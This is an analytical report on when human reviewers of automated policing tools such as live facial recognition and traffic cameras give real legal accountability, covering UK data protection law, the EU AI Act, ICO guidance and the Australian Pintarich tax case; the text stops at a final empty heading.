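# Human review of automated policing: when a person in the loop satisfies legal accountability and when it does not

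## What the human reviewer does in an automated policing system

Police forces and other public authorities use a growing range of automated tools to watch public places, identify people, rank them by risk and penalise them. Some of these tools use cameras to compare the faces of passers-by with photographs of people the police want to find. Others read number plates, search video for guns or estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. This report calls them all public-order systems.

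A reviewer usually stands between the output of such a system and an arrest, a fine or a prison sentence. This person's job is to check the output before or after someone acts on it. Authorities point to the reviewer when critics object that a machine should not decide whom the police stop. For instance, the British Transport Police promises in its *Overt Live Facial Recognition Policy* (2026) that a person will always decide whether to approach someone the cameras have picked out. In *Humans in the Loop*, Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023) point to more than forty government policies that require human involvement in algorithmic decisions, and complain that policymakers rarely spell out what the human is there to do.

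The omission matters because a reviewer can be present and make no difference. The reviewer may lack permission to reject the output, know too little to notice a mistake, or object only after the harm has happened. Review that fails in any of these ways is nominal oversight. Following one alert from beginning to end makes it easier to judge whether the law should accept such review.

### From camera to street

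On 11 May 2026 the Metropolitan Police used live facial recognition in Victoria, central London, setting up temporary cameras, a van and warning signs. The technology compares the faces of passers-by with a police watchlist in real time. Reuters' *On London's streets, facial recognition tests the balance between security and liberty* (2026) follows two alerts from the van to the pavement. The force's public log, *MPS LFR Deployments 2026* (2026), gives the day's figures.

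People had shaped the outcome before anyone walked past the camera. Officers had chosen whose photographs went on the watchlist, which held 17,498 entries, and a senior officer had to authorise the time and place. Someone had also set the threshold at 0.64. *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis* (Holgate and Farbey, 2026), a High Court case about the force's policy, explains how the threshold works. The software converts each watchlist photograph, and each face that passes through the camera's zone of recognition, into a set of numbers called a biometric template, then scores how similar the templates are. A score above the threshold produces an alert, the general term for any output that calls for attention, such as a possible face match or a suspected weapon. If there is no alert, the software immediately deletes the passer-by's template and blurs the face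 on the officers' screens. A lower threshold would find more wanted people but also flag more people who are not on the watchlist.

A reviewer can reject a false alert but cannot catch a match that the system missed. At Victoria, the system scanned an estimated 21,464 faces in a little over five hours and produced three alerts, which were all the reviewers had to check. If a wanted man had walked by and scored just under the threshold, they could not have corrected the error because they would not have seen his face.

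The British Transport Police divide the review of alerts between two people. An operator watches the system, assesses each alert and logs it. An engagement officer then considers whether the person's appearance, the system or the surroundings might have produced a misleading score, and makes the final decision on whether to respond. An alert should not automatically lead to an approach, but the force's policy is that officers will generally speak to the person if the review and a risk assessment support doing so.

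If the operator rejects a mistaken alert from the images alone, the passer-by is unaffected and never learns that the system picked him out. If the mistake is discovered only after officers have engaged with him, he bears the burden of it. The College of Policing's *Terminology* (2022), the shared vocabulary for forces in England and Wales, calls the first a "false alert" and the second a "confirmed false alert".

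The officer who compares the facial images may not be the one who approaches the passenger. Under the Home Office's *Live Facial Recognition Standard Operating Procedures* (2026), written for immigration checks at UK ports, a police officer reviews the alert and refers it to an immigration officer. An immigration officer who agrees sends a description of the passenger to a third officer, who approaches the passenger, establishes their identity and decides what to do. The third officer makes the decision that matters most to the passenger but may never have seen the two images.

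Officers then stop the person. Within an hour at Victoria, they approached a man, questioned him briefly and let him go; the police told Reuters that his alert concerned court-imposed restrictions, not an arrest warrant. About half an hour later, two officers stopped a man in a grey hoodie, handcuffed him and waited for a van to take him into custody. The Metropolitan Police logged all three of the day's alerts as true, with one arrest and two cases of no action. A correct match does not determine what officers should do next. An officer can judge from two photographs whether they show the same man, but has to ask him or check the records to find out whether he has broken a court order or the warrant has lapsed.

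Under the British Transport Police policy, an alert alone cannot justify arrest, search or detention. Officers should make further checks first, but the checks may come afterwards if someone refuses to cooperate and the officer genuinely believes that action cannot wait. A "Silver Commander", who oversees the officers on the street, may suspend or end the whole deployment. This prevents later alerts but does not by itself undo a stop already under way.

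Shaun Thompson's case shows how little a reviewer's doubt can change. In February 2024, near London Bridge station, the Metropolitan Police's system wrongly matched Thompson, a Black community worker, with his brother, who was on the watchlist. Holgate and Farbey recount that the officers doubted the match but still questioned him, made him prove his identity and threatened him with arrest when he declined to give fingerprints. The claim over the policy in force at the time was settled with a payment to Thompson. The police won the April 2026 judgment, which concerned a later policy and whether it left officers too much discretion over where to use the cameras and whom to look for. The judgment did not decide whether the officers had handled his alert adequately.

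### The same chain in other systems

Retrospective face search compares a stored image of an unknown person with a database to produce possible names. At the Metropolitan Police, the images come from CCTV, phones and members of the public, and the database holds custody photographs. A human user decides whether any candidate is a match. The user has more time than an officer in Victoria, who must decide before the person walks away. But the user can't ask the person for identification, and if they accept a mistaken match, the wrong person is named as a suspect in the investigation.

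A traffic camera photographs a vehicle in an apparent offence, and the number plate identifies the registered keeper. In some schemes a member of staff must approve the pictures before a penalty notice goes out. In a fully automatic scheme, a person may not look at the pictures until the motorist contests the notice. Weapon detection leaves the reviewer far less time. Software picks out what looks like a gun in a video feed and sends the frame to a guard or someone at a monitoring centre, who may have seconds to decide whether to call armed police. The officers who respond act on that call and may not have seen the frame.

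Risk scores go to an official who has to make a decision anyway, such as a judge at sentencing. In a 2016 ruling quoted by Crootof and colleagues, the Wisconsin Supreme Court said that a court may rely on parts of an assessment from COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending, and reject others. Because the judge still decides the sentence, the score can cause harm only by influencing what the judge believes about the defendant.

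### In the loop and on the loop

Engineers and lawyers describe these arrangements with the metaphor of a loop. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes the common usage, in which a human in the loop takes an active part in the system's operation, a human on the loop supervises and steps in only when necessary, and a human out of the loop gives no direct input. The metaphor is little help in classifying the role of an official who must press a button to approve each fine and always does so.

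Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the spatial picture with a causal test of what a decision process would produce if the human did nothing. If it would produce no decision, the human is in the loop and the role is constitutive; they call it a gate. If it would produce a decision by default, but the human could prevent, modify or override it, the human is on the loop and the role is corrective, like a switch. They illustrate this with two adjacent levels from an older scale of automation. At the first level, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At the next, it goes ahead unless the human vetoes the suggestion within a limited time. A distracted operator therefore blocks every suggestion under the approval rule but lets every one through under the veto rule.

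By this test, the engagement officer at Victoria was a gate for the stop, because no stop happens until an officer decides to make one. There was no gate for the alert, because the software issues alerts on its own. As Baum and Laux acknowledge, the answer depends on which decision is being assessed. The Silver Commander is a switch, because the cameras keep scanning until someone halts them. Slower kinds of correction also count as on the loop. The British Transport Police must hold a debrief within 31 days of each deployment, which can improve the next deployment but cannot reverse a stop. Limits that people set in advance, such as the threshold, also count if someone later revises them based on results.

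A mandatory sign-off remains a gate even when it becomes routine, because nothing happens without the person's approval. A clerk who approves every output unread is still fully in the loop, so having a "human in the loop" is not a safeguard in itself. Baum and Laux use "overseer" only for someone who is prepared and positioned to monitor the process consciously and to intervene so as to reduce its risks substantially. They also define oversight as a corrective role outside the main chain of decision. This fits street policing less well, because an engagement officer who rejects a bad match corrects the system by withholding approval within that chain. On their account one person can hold both roles, but they warn that someone who helps to run a process may lose the distance needed to criticise it. A court that knows a person's approval is required can place that person in the chain, but it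 cannot infer from this how good the check is.

### What the person is for

Crootof and colleagues list nine purposes that a human may serve in an automated decision, and one person may serve several at once. Some, such as slowing the system down, matter a good deal to the person the police stop, while others, such as preserving jobs, have little to do with that person.

The reviewer's most obvious job is to correct simple errors, outputs that are right in general but wrong for this person's circumstances, and systematic bias. Michigan's unemployment agency used a program called MIDAS that flagged benefit claimants for fraud without human involvement. It sent questionnaires to mailboxes that people often did not monitor and, when no answer came, began to take money from their wages and tax refunds. A later audit found that 93 percent of these automated findings were wrong, compared with 44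 percent where a human had reviewed the case. Review probably helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed in other ways, and a reviewer who is wrong nearly half the time is a weak safeguard. After a class action, the state committed to involving a human in every fraud determination.

A person can also give reasons, which those affected need to contest a decision. A reviewer who does not know how the output was produced can only rationalise it afterwards. A related purpose is respect for the person affected. Some argue that letting a machine decide something important about people treats them as objects. In the strong form of this view, a human presence is valuable in itself. In the weaker form, which Crootof and colleagues find more palatable, the human must do something, such as take account of individual circumstances or give the person a chance to object. Thompson's stop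 supports the weaker form, because he dealt with human beings throughout and still came away angry and distressed.

A human reviewer may also be there to bear responsibility for the decision. Crootof and colleagues say a human might legitimately do so if they have the "power, information, judgment, and time" to make the final decision. But institutions can also assign responsibility to someone who has none of these. The researchers M.C. Elish and Tim Hwang call such a person a "liability sponge", who absorbs legal and moral blame. Elish's term "moral crumple zone" also describes who benefits, since the operator takes the blame while the system and the people who designed, bought and deployed it avoid it. A reviewer may even be there only to show that somebody has done something about automation. Crootof and colleagues suspect that many reviewers serve this purpose, though they don't give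 a count.

### Three criteria and three strands of accountability

The power, information, judgment and time that a reviewer needs can be grouped into three criteria for genuine review: authority, current understanding and power to intervene. Authority means that the reviewer is legally entitled to decide and is allowed in practice to reject the system's output. An engagement officer has it on paper but would lose it in practice if supervisors punished refusals. Current understanding means knowing enough about the system, the person affected and the situation at that moment to notice an error. The immigration officer who approaches a passenger with only a description may lack it, even if both colleagues at the screen had it. Power to intervene means being able to make a refusal or a stop take effect before the harm happens. A guard who realises that the "gun" is an umbrella, but cannot reach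 the armed officers already on their way, lacks this power despite having authority and current understanding.

Full legal accountability requires three things: a validly made decision, someone who must explain it, and someone who bears the legal consequences if it was wrong. Each requires something different of the reviewer. Validity may depend on whether a human took part and how meaningfully, which data protection and AI statutes regulate, or on whether an arresting officer had sufficient grounds. The reviewer can explain the decision, but the police force can also have a duty to explain it. The officer, the force or the supplier may bear the consequences, and sometimes nobody does.

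A reviewer can therefore satisfy one strand of accountability without satisfying the others. A clerk who approves every penalty notice unread might make the notices formally valid and take the blame for the first one that goes badly wrong, yet be unable to explain any of them. Saying that "a person makes the final decision" answers critics only if it is clear which strand, if any, such a nominal reviewer satisfies.

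## What data protection and AI laws require of the reviewer

The validity of an automated decision can depend on how much a person contributed to it. Data protection law controls what organisations may do with information about people, and AI law sets duties for those who build and use certain systems. Both require the person's contribution to meet a standard, so having someone in the loop is not enough. The laws express this standard in three different phrases, "solely automated", "meaningful human involvement" and "effectively overseen", and the wording affects what evidence a court needs.

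### Three legal phrases

"Solely automated" is the oldest of the three. It comes from Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which the UK kept a version of after leaving the EU. As Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019) explains, Article 22 imposes strict conditions on decisions that a machine makes with little or no human input and that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. Section 49 of the UK's Data Protection Act, in *Part 3 Law enforcement processing* (2018), similarly barred police forces from taking a significant decision "based solely on automated processing" unless the law required or authorised it.

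If "solely" is read literally, the rule does not apply when a human did anything at all, so a clerk who pressed "approve" on every penalty notice would be enough. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, rejected this reading. By 2019 it was advising that reviewers should check the system's recommendation and should not "routinely" apply it. A court that followed this advice would have to ask what the reviewer did. But the advice was only guidance, and section 49 defined "significant decision" but not "solely".

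Section 50A of the *Data Protection Act 2018* now defines a decision as solely automated if it lacks "meaningful human involvement". The ICO, in *Meaningful human involvement*, treats this wording as confirmation of its long-held view that a rubber stamp does not count. A court must now judge the quality of the human contribution to the particular decision under challenge, and careful work elsewhere in the process is not a substitute.

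The EU's AI Act, which regulates AI systems according to their risk, uses the phrase "effectively overseen". This standard concerns the system in use and whether the people watching it can control it, while "meaningful human involvement" concerns a single decision, so the two can give different results. An officer on a well-staffed and well-designed system might approve one alert without looking at it. The system could still be effectively overseen, but that decision would have no meaningful human involvement. Another officer might examine an alert properly on a system that nobody can really control, and that decision could have meaningful human involvement even though the system is not effectively overseen.

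### What a police force may do without a person

The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced sections 49 and 50 with new sections 50A to 50D, which have been fully in force since 5 February 2026. They cover law enforcement processing, broadly the use of personal data to prevent, investigate or prosecute crime. Public bodies that use data for other purposes, such as paying benefits, come under similar provisions in Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR.

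Section 49 banned automated significant decisions unless a law allowed them. Under the new sections, a force may generally make such decisions but must provide safeguards for the person affected, and the ban remains only for decisions that use sensitive data. The ICO, quoted on Inside Privacy, a blog by the law firm Covington, describes the parallel change in the UK GDPR as a move "from a prohibition with exceptions to a right of challenge with safeguards". A force without specific legal authority used to need a human reviewer before it could make a significant decision, but now it can often decide without one if it is willing to account for the decision to the person afterwards.

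The rules apply only to a significant decision, which section 50A defines as one that has an adverse legal effect on someone or a similarly significant adverse effect. The UK GDPR's definition does not include the word "adverse". Under the police version, a system can therefore decide to leave someone alone without engaging these sections, even if that decision is wrong. A fine clearly qualifies as significant, and being handcuffed and taken to a police station surely does too. A two-minute conversation on the pavement is harder to classify, and the statute gives no examples.

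Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision was reached by profiling. The ICO's law enforcement guidance, *Right not to be subject to automated decision-making*, describes profiling as automated processing intended to evaluate characteristics such as a person's behaviour, reliability or movements. A score for the risk of reoffending fits that description better than face recognition, which is used to establish who someone is rather than what they are like. Section 50A does not specify how much weight profiling should carry. In its guidance on the UK GDPR, the ICO says profiling should be taken seriously because it is often too complex for a reviewer to explain or challenge fully. On that reasoning, an official given only a risk score must do more to make the involvement meaningful than a clerk comparing a number plate with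 a photograph of a car.

The surviving ban, in Section 50B, applies to decisions based even partly on "sensitive processing", which includes using biometric data to identify someone and therefore covers facial recognition. A force may take such a decision without meaningful human involvement only if the person has explicitly consented to all the processing behind it, or if the law requires or authorises the decision. A wanted man walking past a police van has not consented, so the force would need legal authority. Section 50B leaves open how specific that authority must be, and a force and a claimant would probably disagree about whether general policing powers are enough. For comparable data, the UK GDPR requires a substantial public interest condition as well as legal authority. Section 50B does not, although separate restrictions on sensitive data still apply to the police.

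If a force does take a solely automated decision, section 50C requires four safeguards. The force must:

- give the person information about the decision;
- let the person make representations about it;
- let the person obtain human intervention;
- let the person contest it.

These safeguards mostly apply after the decision. That may be soon enough for a motorist, who can have a wrong penalty cancelled before paying it, but it is much less useful to a man whom officers have already stopped in front of a crowd. The information could still help him afterwards. The law firm Slaughter and May notes that the ICO, in its draft guidance on the equivalent UK GDPR duty, wants organisations to explain the actual outcome and the aspects of the person's case that influenced it, rather than repeat a general privacy notice. For a face match, this would presumably mean telling the man that the system had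 matched him with someone on the watchlist.

A police force need not provide any of the four safeguards where an exemption is required to avoid obstructing an investigation or legal procedure, to avoid prejudicing the prevention or detection of crime, or to protect public security, national security or other people's rights. It must then reconsider the decision as soon as reasonably practicable, with meaningful human involvement. The exemption is understandable, since telling a suspect about an automated decision during an investigation might also warn his accomplices. But because it applies only where it is "required", a force should not be able to use it merely because explanations are inconvenient.

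Even so, later reconsideration is a poor replacement for the safeguards. A person who doesn't know about the decision can't correct the facts behind it. Shaun Thompson, whom the Metropolitan Police's cameras confused with his brother, could show officers who he was because they were standing in front of him. Someone reconsidering the same match from a file might have only the two photographs that the software wrongly matched. Reconsideration also has no fixed deadline, whereas under the old rules, as the ICO's police guidance describes them, a person had one month to ask for a review and the force had one month to respond. The exemption removes the safeguards in section 50C but not the ban in section 50B, so a force that lacked legal authority for an automated decision based on someone's face could not make the decision lawful by having an officer reconsider it the next day.

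Section 50D allows the Secretary of State, the responsible minister, to make regulations declaring that there is, or is not, meaningful human involvement in particular kinds of case. The power covers both the original decision and any reconsideration, and both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations. A minister could tighten the test, for instance by declaring that an officer who has seen only a text description of a match is not meaningfully involved. A minister could also loosen it by declaring that an officer's visual check always counts. A court would then have to treat the check as meaningful even if the evidence showed that the officer had barely glanced at the screen, unless the regulations were unlawful.

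The minister's power over the four safeguards is more limited. Regulations may add to them, set out how and when forces must provide them, or rule that some measure is inadequate. Section 50D does not expressly allow the minister to delete a safeguard. But a regulation declaring a common police practice to be meaningful involvement would have much the same effect, because the safeguards would no longer apply to decisions made that way.

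### What the regulator counts as meaningful

The statute doesn't list what a reviewer must do. The fullest account so far is the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). Under this guidance, the reviewer should assess the decision early enough to affect the result and should be able to influence it. The reviewer also needs discretion and authority to change the decision, enough training to understand how the system works and where it goes wrong, and an understanding of the data and factors behind the particular case. The ICO does not present these criteria as exhaustive.

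These requirements cover much of what this report means by authority, current understanding and power to intervene. Under the ICO's test, the person must be involved before the organisation applies the decision and while a change is still possible. If a traffic office posts penalties automatically and someone looks at the photographs only when a motorist complains, no human was involved in the original decision.

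The criteria apply to every decision. The ICO considers spot checks insufficient because the decisions that nobody checks have no meaningful human involvement. If the traffic office examined one notice in twenty before posting, the other nineteen would still be solely automated, however good the sample was as quality control. The ICO also wants organisations to record how the human took part, although it is difficult to tell from such records whether the review was genuine.

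The ICO does not count people who only design or build a system as involved in its decisions, because they finish their work long before any decision about an individual. It also treats a process as automated where a person only enters the data and the system does the rest. In live facial recognition, people exercise a great deal of judgement in setting the watchlist and the threshold. At Victoria, those choices had more influence on who might be stopped than anything the reviewers did that day, but on the ICO's approach they would still not amount to involvement in a particular stop.

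Decisions made in advance could matter more under the ICO's distinction between a system that evaluates someone and one that simply applies a rule a human has already set. In the ICO's example, a business decides which payment cards to accept and programs a machine to reject the others. The human has made the decision, so the machine makes none. A police force might make the same argument about a facial recognition threshold of 0.64, but it would be weak, because the software has to analyse a face and estimate its similarity to another before it can apply the threshold. An automatic speeding penalty is closer to the payment card example, because the camera measures a speed and compares it with a limit. The ICO lists penalties and fines among decisions with legal effects, but it doesn't work through a traffic case, and an authority could at least argue that its camera makes no "decision" for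 a reviewer to be involved in.

Another of the ICO's examples sets a lower standard than its criteria. An automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a human resources manager reviews the data and decides to issue a warning. The ICO says that this decision has meaningful human involvement, but does not say how closely the manager looked at the data or whether the manager would know if the clock was faulty. A police force could read the example as approval for any review in which a named officer sees the data before a decision is made. A court ought to give the stricter criteria more weight than the example.

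The guidance is not final, so it is uncertain how much weight to give it. The ICO (2026) consulted on it from 31 March to 29 May. ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), a report on online advertising dated 13 November, still described the regulator's products on automated decisions as forthcoming. Its list of planned guidance, ICO's *Technology*, gives "Winter 2026" as the date for the final version. A statutory code of practice should follow. Mondaq's *The UK ICO's New Statutory Duty To Produce An AI Code* explains that the code will cover automated decisions by the police as well as those under the UK GDPR, and that courts will have to take it into account where relevant. The code is not expected to take effect until 2027.

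The draft has a second limitation for policing. It interprets only the UK GDPR, and its introduction, ICO's *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), refers law enforcement bodies to a separate guide. That guide is under review and still describes the old ban. Its account of a proper human review is nonetheless demanding, requiring the reviewer to carefully analyse the decision, consider all the available input and output data, and have the "authority and competence" to change the result. Because Parliament used the phrase "meaningful human involvement" in both the UK GDPR and the law enforcement provisions, a court would probably read them together. But the draft does not settle how the test applies to an officer on the street.

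The police guide describes solely automated decisions with adverse outcomes as rare in law enforcement. That claim deserves some suspicion, because it depends on how many of the officers who approve automated outputs are meaningfully involved, which is disputed. The ICO considered updating its general guidance and leaving the police guide for later. In *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026), its draft assessment of the new guidance's likely effects, it preferred to update both, partly because the narrower option would leave gaps in protection. The public could comment on the general guidance, but the ICO plans to consult only selected stakeholders about the police version.

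### An officer who confirms every alert in seconds

Suppose a police officer reviews live facial recognition alerts on a tablet. He confirms each one within three seconds and has not rejected any in six months. Colleagues nearby stop whoever he identifies. The force describes him as the human who makes the final decision.

Under UK law, a court would first have to identify the decision. It should look for meaningful human involvement in the stop and in any arrest that follows, because those are what adversely affect the passer-by. The alert might also fit the ICO's definition of a "decision", which includes an outcome that may influence what someone does next, but an alert that everyone ignores does the passer-by no harm. The court might find meaningful involvement in the stop or the arrest and not in the other. For example, an officer who detains a man because of the alert, then checks his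 documents and the warrant before arresting him, has contributed far more to the arrest than to the stop.

The three seconds would count against the force but wouldn't decide the case, because a person can sometimes see at a glance that two photographs show the same face. Confirming every alert wouldn't settle it either, since a careful reviewer should do that if every alert is correct. A court would need to know whether the officer opened both images, whether he had learned what a false match tends to look like, and what would have happened to him if he had rejected the match. If he taps "confirm" when the tablet buzzes and looks at the picture afterwards, he fails the ICO's criteria even if the force's policy gives him full authority to change the decision, because he never assessed it before confirming.

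Even if the man with the tablet contributes nothing, his colleague's involvement could be meaningful if she, as the engagement officer on the street, compares the images independently and considers what the man in front of her looks like. If she simply stops the person her colleague points at, she adds no human judgement. The same difficulty arises at UK ports, where the officer who approaches a passenger may have only a description. A court would have to ask whether someone in the chain had really assessed the match, and whether that assessment could still affect what the last officer did.

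If nobody did, the stop was solely automated. If it was also serious enough to count as a significant decision, section 50B would apply, because the decision rested on biometric data. The force would then have to show that the law required or authorised it to stop the man in this way. If it could not, the stop would breach section 50B, even though an officer was present. Even if it could, the force would still owe him the four safeguards, or a later reconsideration if it could justify the exemption.

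A finding of meaningful involvement would prove little. The officers who stopped Thompson plainly exercised some judgement of their own, since they doubted the match. But the definition does not require the judgement to be good, and a human can be meaningfully involved in a decision that is unreasonable or unlawful for other reasons.

Under the AI Act, the inquiry would focus on the police force as the "deployer", the Act's word for the body using the system. The EU has postponed the relevant duties. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) explains that an amending law, in force since 27 July 2026, moved the start date for high-risk systems in areas such as biometrics and law enforcement to 2 December 2027. The Act's prohibitions have applied since February 2025, but a person stopped today could not yet rely on the high-risk duties. Systems on the market before the new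 date are generally exempt from those duties unless their design changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities come under a separate rule, so a police force's older system may not stay exempt.

Once the duties apply, the officer's six-month record becomes more useful as evidence. In the UK case, it has to help show what he did during one stop. A regulator assessing whether a system is effectively overseen could treat the whole pattern as a warning that it isn't, and could ask why no supervisor noticed. The force would also have to show that it had chosen and prepared a suitable person. Mondaq's *The Digital Omnibus On AI Enters Into Force Today* (2026) notes that Article 26(2) keeps specific competence and training requirements for deployers of high-risk systems. These are stricter than the Act's general rule on AI literacy, which the amendments relaxed so that organisations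 must take steps to support their staff's understanding of AI but need not guarantee that each person reaches a sufficient level.

Training doesn't guarantee effective review, though. The officer with the tablet might have passed every course and still not be looking at the photographs, which would make him useless as a check on the system. A breach of the AI Act's duties also wouldn't automatically make the stop a solely automated decision under data protection law. A force may have to answer two questions about the same officer, with partly different evidence: whether it met the AI Act's duties, and whether his involvement was enough that the stop was not solely automated.

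### The reward for adding a person

The UK rules give a force a strong reason to involve a person in automated decisions. If that involvement is meaningful, neither the ban in section 50B nor the safeguards in section 50C apply; otherwise both apply in full, with no intermediate category. A force may have to spend a good deal on careful reviewers to meet this test properly, while a quick approval costs almost nothing and is indistinguishable from careful review on an organisation chart.

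There is evidence that organisations respond to this reward, at least outside policing. In its draft impact assessment, the ICO observes that many classify their systems as "decision support" or "AI-enabled analytics" because a decision counts as automated only when meaningful human involvement is absent. The ICO infers that truly automated decisions are uncommon, since many systems retain some human involvement. That inference is too generous, because the law requires the involvement to be meaningful, and the ICO's own work on recruitment suggests that the labels are unreliable. Between March 2025 and January 2026 it engaged with more than 30 employers. Inside Privacy reports that many described their tools as supporting a human decision when, in practice, there was often no meaningful human involvement. The employers took part voluntarily, so the finding can't be used to estimate how often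 police forces make the same mistake. It does show that an organisation's own description, even a sincere one, is weak evidence of meaningful human involvement.

Surveys have the same weakness. According to the impact assessment, 84 percent of UK organisations using AI said they checked its outputs and 2 percent reported no oversight, but only 67 percent reported significant checking. An organisation in which someone occasionally reads an output could truthfully report checking outputs without meeting any of the ICO's criteria.

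With the word "meaningful" in the statute, a force can no longer make the crudest argument from its text, that one keystroke by one officer makes a decision human. The ICO has kept to this position in newer settings, including online advertising. Hunton's *UK ICO Publishes Report on Data Protection Expectations for AI-Enabled Online Advertising*, a law firm's account of the ICO's November report, notes that some human involvement does not necessarily take a decision outside the rules, and that reviewing the results afterwards is not enough for meaningful oversight. Advertising is very different from policing, but the underlying legal phrase is the same.

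The test is hard to enforce because the police force applies it first. If a force wrongly decides that its reviewers are meaningfully involved, it will conclude that section 50C does not apply and will not tell people that they were subject to an automated decision. Someone who hears only that "an officer decided" has little reason to suspect otherwise, and so may never bring a challenge. The person affected therefore usually can't expose the mistake, though an ICO audit or a court case brought on other grounds could.

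Even an honest classification can produce odd results. Two motorists could receive the same mistaken penalty, one issued by a machine without human review and the other approved by a tired clerk after half a minute. If that half-minute counts as meaningful review, only the first motorist has a right under these provisions to make representations and have a human look at the case. The second must rely on whatever ordinary appeal exists. A rule that withdraws protection whenever a reviewer takes a meaningful part rests on the assumption that such reviewers are considerably more reliable than the ones who checked Michigan's fraud findings.

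A reviewer looking at an alert sees what the system supplies, while a person making representations afterwards can add what it lacks, such as a driving licence or the fact that he has a brother. Careful review beforehand therefore does not fully replace the later safeguards. There is still a reasonable defence of not requiring both, since officers use computers for nearly everything and a force could not sensibly offer a special right of challenge every time software had contributed to a decision. Omitting the safeguards is easiest to justify where the reviewer already has the kind of information the person could add, and hardest where the reviewer sees only the system's output.

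The AI Act creates less of this temptation because it requires a competent reviewer for high-risk systems, among other duties. Adding a reviewer therefore helps a force comply with those duties and does not by itself exempt it from them. Classification can still be disputed, because some AI systems used in law enforcement do not count as high-risk. In the UK, the government intends to introduce a separate legal framework for police use of facial recognition and similar technologies, with specific powers, obligations and an independent oversight body, as the Society for Computers and Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up* reports. Parliament could use it to give everyone stopped after a face match an explanation and a right of challenge, whether or not the reviewer's involvement was meaningful. Forces would then have no reason to exaggerate their reviewers' role to avoid those two obligations.

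## Authority: whether the reviewer decides and may say no

The ICO's draft guidance calls for a reviewer with the authority to change a decision. Courts enforced a version of that requirement long before penalty notices were automated. When a statute gives a power to a particular official, that official must be the one who uses it, and a decision by somebody else can be invalid even if it is sensible. But legal authority isn't enough if the officer can't refuse in practice, whether because a supervisor forbids it, the software offers no way to do it, or the officer wrongly believes that someone more senior has to approve.

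### Delegation, dictation and fettering

Delegation is common and usually lawful. Australia's Commissioner of Taxation can waive interest on late tax but receives too many requests to consider each one personally, so the Commissioner delegated the power to Deputy Commissioners. Other officers may use it in a Deputy's name. Delegation is unlawful when the statute does not allow the recipient to hold the power. A police force would face this problem if it let a private contractor decide whom to fine, and might face it if it let a computer program decide.

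Acting under dictation is harder to spot because the right person signs the decision. Suppose a sergeant has the power to detain people, and her inspector orders her to detain everyone the cameras flag. If she obeys without forming her own view, she is carrying out the inspector's decision, and the detention may be invalid unless the law lets the inspector give such orders. She could have asked for advice and agreed with it, as long as she made the decision herself. If a standing rule requires officers to follow every alert, the dictation comes from whoever wrote the rule, not from the software.

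An official can fetter a discretion without anyone else's involvement, by adopting a fixed rule and refusing to consider exceptions. A traffic office may have a policy of fining every driver who crosses on red, but an official with the power to waive fines must be willing to hear from a driver who crossed to make way for an ambulance. *Automated decision-making* (2025), from the Office of Parliamentary Counsel, which drafts Australia's federal legislation, warns that Senate committees will ask whether an automated system might fetter a discretion by inflexibly applying preset criteria to cases that deserve individual consideration. Most software is built to apply preset criteria, so the danger arises wherever the official has a real choice. Where the law fixes one penalty for each measured speed, there may be no discretion to fetter.

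### The tax officer who did not read his letter

All three doctrines assume that somebody made a decision. An Australian tax case tested what happens when a computer sends out what looks like a decision but no official has made one.

In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about $1.16 million, of which roughly $335,000 was interest. His accountant asked the office to waive all the interest. Ian Celantano, an officer in Hobart, handled the request. He spoke to both men in early December and then typed some details into a computer template. The resulting letter, dated 8 December, said the office agreed to accept $839,115.43 by 30 January, a "payout figure" that included estimated interest. Relying on the letter, Pintarich borrowed from his bank and paid the full amount. The office later maintained that it had never waived the interest, and in 2016 it agreed to waive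 only a very small part.

Pintarich argued that the tax office had already used its power in December 2014 and could not decide again. His appeal, the Federal Court of Australia's *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation* (2018), depended on what Celantano had been thinking. Celantano had not read the letter before it went out and had not meant it to mention interest. He also believed that any waiver above $75,000 needed a more senior officer's approval, but he had legal authority to waive the whole sum. According to the tax office's account in Accountants Daily's *Fulsome survey of facts and evidence required*, the system did not let him change the letter's wording or its interest calculation.

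Two of the three judges, Moshinsky and Derrington, accepted that Pintarich had read the letter in the natural way but ruled against him. They held that an official could waive the interest only by reaching a conclusion through a mental process and then expressing it in an outward act. Celantano had caused the letter to go out but had reached no conclusion about the waiver, so the letter did not express a decision. The judges acknowledged that this might seem unfair. In October 2018 the High Court refused to hear a further appeal because it had too little prospect of success (The Tax Institute, 2018).

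The third judge, Kerr, would have held the office to its letter. He thought it would undermine administrative law if officials could disown an apparent decision because their words did not match their thoughts. If Celantano had dictated a letter and signed it without noticing a typist's error, the office could not have treated the letter as having no legal effect. Kerr would have looked at whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether outsiders would take the result for a decision. He also warned that the expectation of a human mental process might be "rapidly becoming an artefact of the past". *Deliberation and automation*, an academic article on the case, likewise argues for a flexible, modern interpretation of what counts as a decision.

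The majority's approach could help or hurt a motorist. If a clerk releases a batch of penalty notices without opening any of them, the motorist could argue that nobody decided to impose the fine. But Pintarich was relying on a letter in his favour, and the approach helped the agency. If a traffic office wrote to a motorist cancelling a fine, it might likewise argue later that the letter had no effect because no official had thought about the case. An agency with a nominal reviewer could then use its own failure to review the case against the person who relied on the letter. Kerr's approach avoids this and still lets the motorist challenge the unread penalty as a badly made decision.

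The ruling sets a low standard for the mental process. Celantano had thought about when Pintarich should pay, and the majority treated that part of the letter as a real conclusion. He had not decided the waiver request. A clerk who clicks "approve" knowing that each click fines someone has arguably reached a conclusion, although a very poor one. *Pintarich* therefore helps a challenger most when the official never addressed the question, and much less when the official addressed it carelessly. The majority also accepted that their general description of a decision might not apply to every legal issue.

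A legislature can avoid the difficulty by letting a computer decide. Kerr pointed to Australia's Business Names Registration Act, under which a computer program can make decisions that count as the agency's own. The human's authority then depends on whether the statute lets someone replace the computer's decision. In its *Instructor Guidance Note Automated decision-making* (2026), the Office of Parliamentary Counsel advises those preparing such laws to consider whether a replacement decision should be open to merits review, in which a reviewer considers the case afresh.

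### The same click in Hollywood and Aventura

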